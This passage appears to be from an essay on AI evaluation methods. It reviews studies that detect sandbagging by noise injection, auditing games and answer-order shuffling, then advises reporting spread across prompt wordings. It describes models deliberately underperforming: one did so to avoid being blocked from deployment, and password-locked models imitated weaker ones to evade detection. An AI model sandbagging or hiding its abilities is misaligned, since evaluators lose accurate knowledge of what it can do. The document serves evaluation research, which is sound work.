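Unstable results may be evidence about a model, and averaging can erase that evidence. For example, instability may be a sign of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) looks for sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's parameters instead of its prompts. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, but it may raise the score of one that is, by disrupting whatever causes the sandbagging before it destroys the ability itself.

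They increased the noise in about 100 small steps, repeated this with five random draws, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were answering honestly, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models told to answer badly. An average over all the noisy versions would have hidden much of this difference, because the evidence comes from the few versions that improve, and most of the stronger noise damages the model.

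The most realistic case involved Mistral Large. It was told to do its best, but it came across a note explaining that a high score in arithmetic would prevent its deployment. It answered 20 of 30 problems correctly, and its written reasoning often mentioned the note. Two noisy versions of the model answered all 30 correctly without mentioning it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each answer had a two-thirds chance of being right, a perfect score would occur about five times in a million attempts, and the chance of at least one in 500 attempts would be roughly 0.3 percent.

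The method did less well on models built to escape detection. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another tried to identify them. When the researchers later added noise, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. The ratio was typically about 2 for models that were only told to underperform.

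Tice and colleagues had found ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 for two models with passwords, so the password alone does not explain the weak result. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise can sometimes show that a model is capable of more, but it cannot show whether the model is hiding anything, because honest models can also have abilities that a test fails to bring out. Training on one correct example worked better. It recovered the hidden performance every time, although it also improved some honest models.

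Shuffling the answer options can give a similar clue. Evaluators often shuffle them and average the results so that a preference for certain positions does not affect the score. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, kept the results for each position separate. He told a small Llama 3 model to underperform on ten-option questions, and its accuracy fell from 38 to about 22 percent. But the model got 72 percent right when the correct answer was option E and 4 percent when it was option A. It was mostly picking letters from the middle of the list, regardless of which answers they stood for.

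A weak model answering as well as it could might also have an overall accuracy of 22 percent. But the clue comes from only one model, because the other two in the study did not follow the instruction to underperform. It would also fail to detect a model that imitates a weaker model's answers, which is how the trained models in the auditing game defeated tests based on answers alone.

### What to report beside the mean

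An evaluator who publishes a mean should also report the spread across wordings, the worst result, the number of draws and how they were made. For example, Zhou and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 370 requests, running each request once in each of five wordings at temperature zero. On average, 10.2 percent of the answers were harmful, and the rate ranged from 6.5 to 14.9 percent across wordings. For 27.8 percent of the requests, at least one wording produced a harmful answer, and for 38.6 percent, the model refused some wordings but not others.

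The worst result means little without the number of wordings, because it can only get worse as an evaluator adds more. In the same study, one wording exposed on average about half of the requests that failed under any of the five wordings, and three wordings exposed 85 percent. Comparing one model's worst of five with another's worst of 50 would be unfair to the second. The mean doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to keep it in the report.

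A safety score should be reported with both the number of wordings and the number of runs per wording. Running 20 wordings once each and running one wording 20 times both give 20 answers, but the first shows little about how much answers vary by chance, and the second shows nothing about the effect of wording. Repeating at least some of the wordings gives an estimate of the chance variation.

Evaluators should report who or what wrote the wordings, which languages and styles they include, and whether anyone checked that they still ask for the same thing. If evaluators drop some wordings because of that check, they should give the results with and without them. The researchers who studied pushback kept their flawed paraphrases and added a second round of grading instead, because changing the paraphrases after seeing the results would have let them tune the test to the models.

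Results for wordings found by an attack need to be reported separately. Including them would make the average depend on how many the evaluator happened to add, and it would describe neither ordinary users nor attackers. The useful figures for an attack are how many attempts it took to find a wording that works and how often that wording works when repeated.
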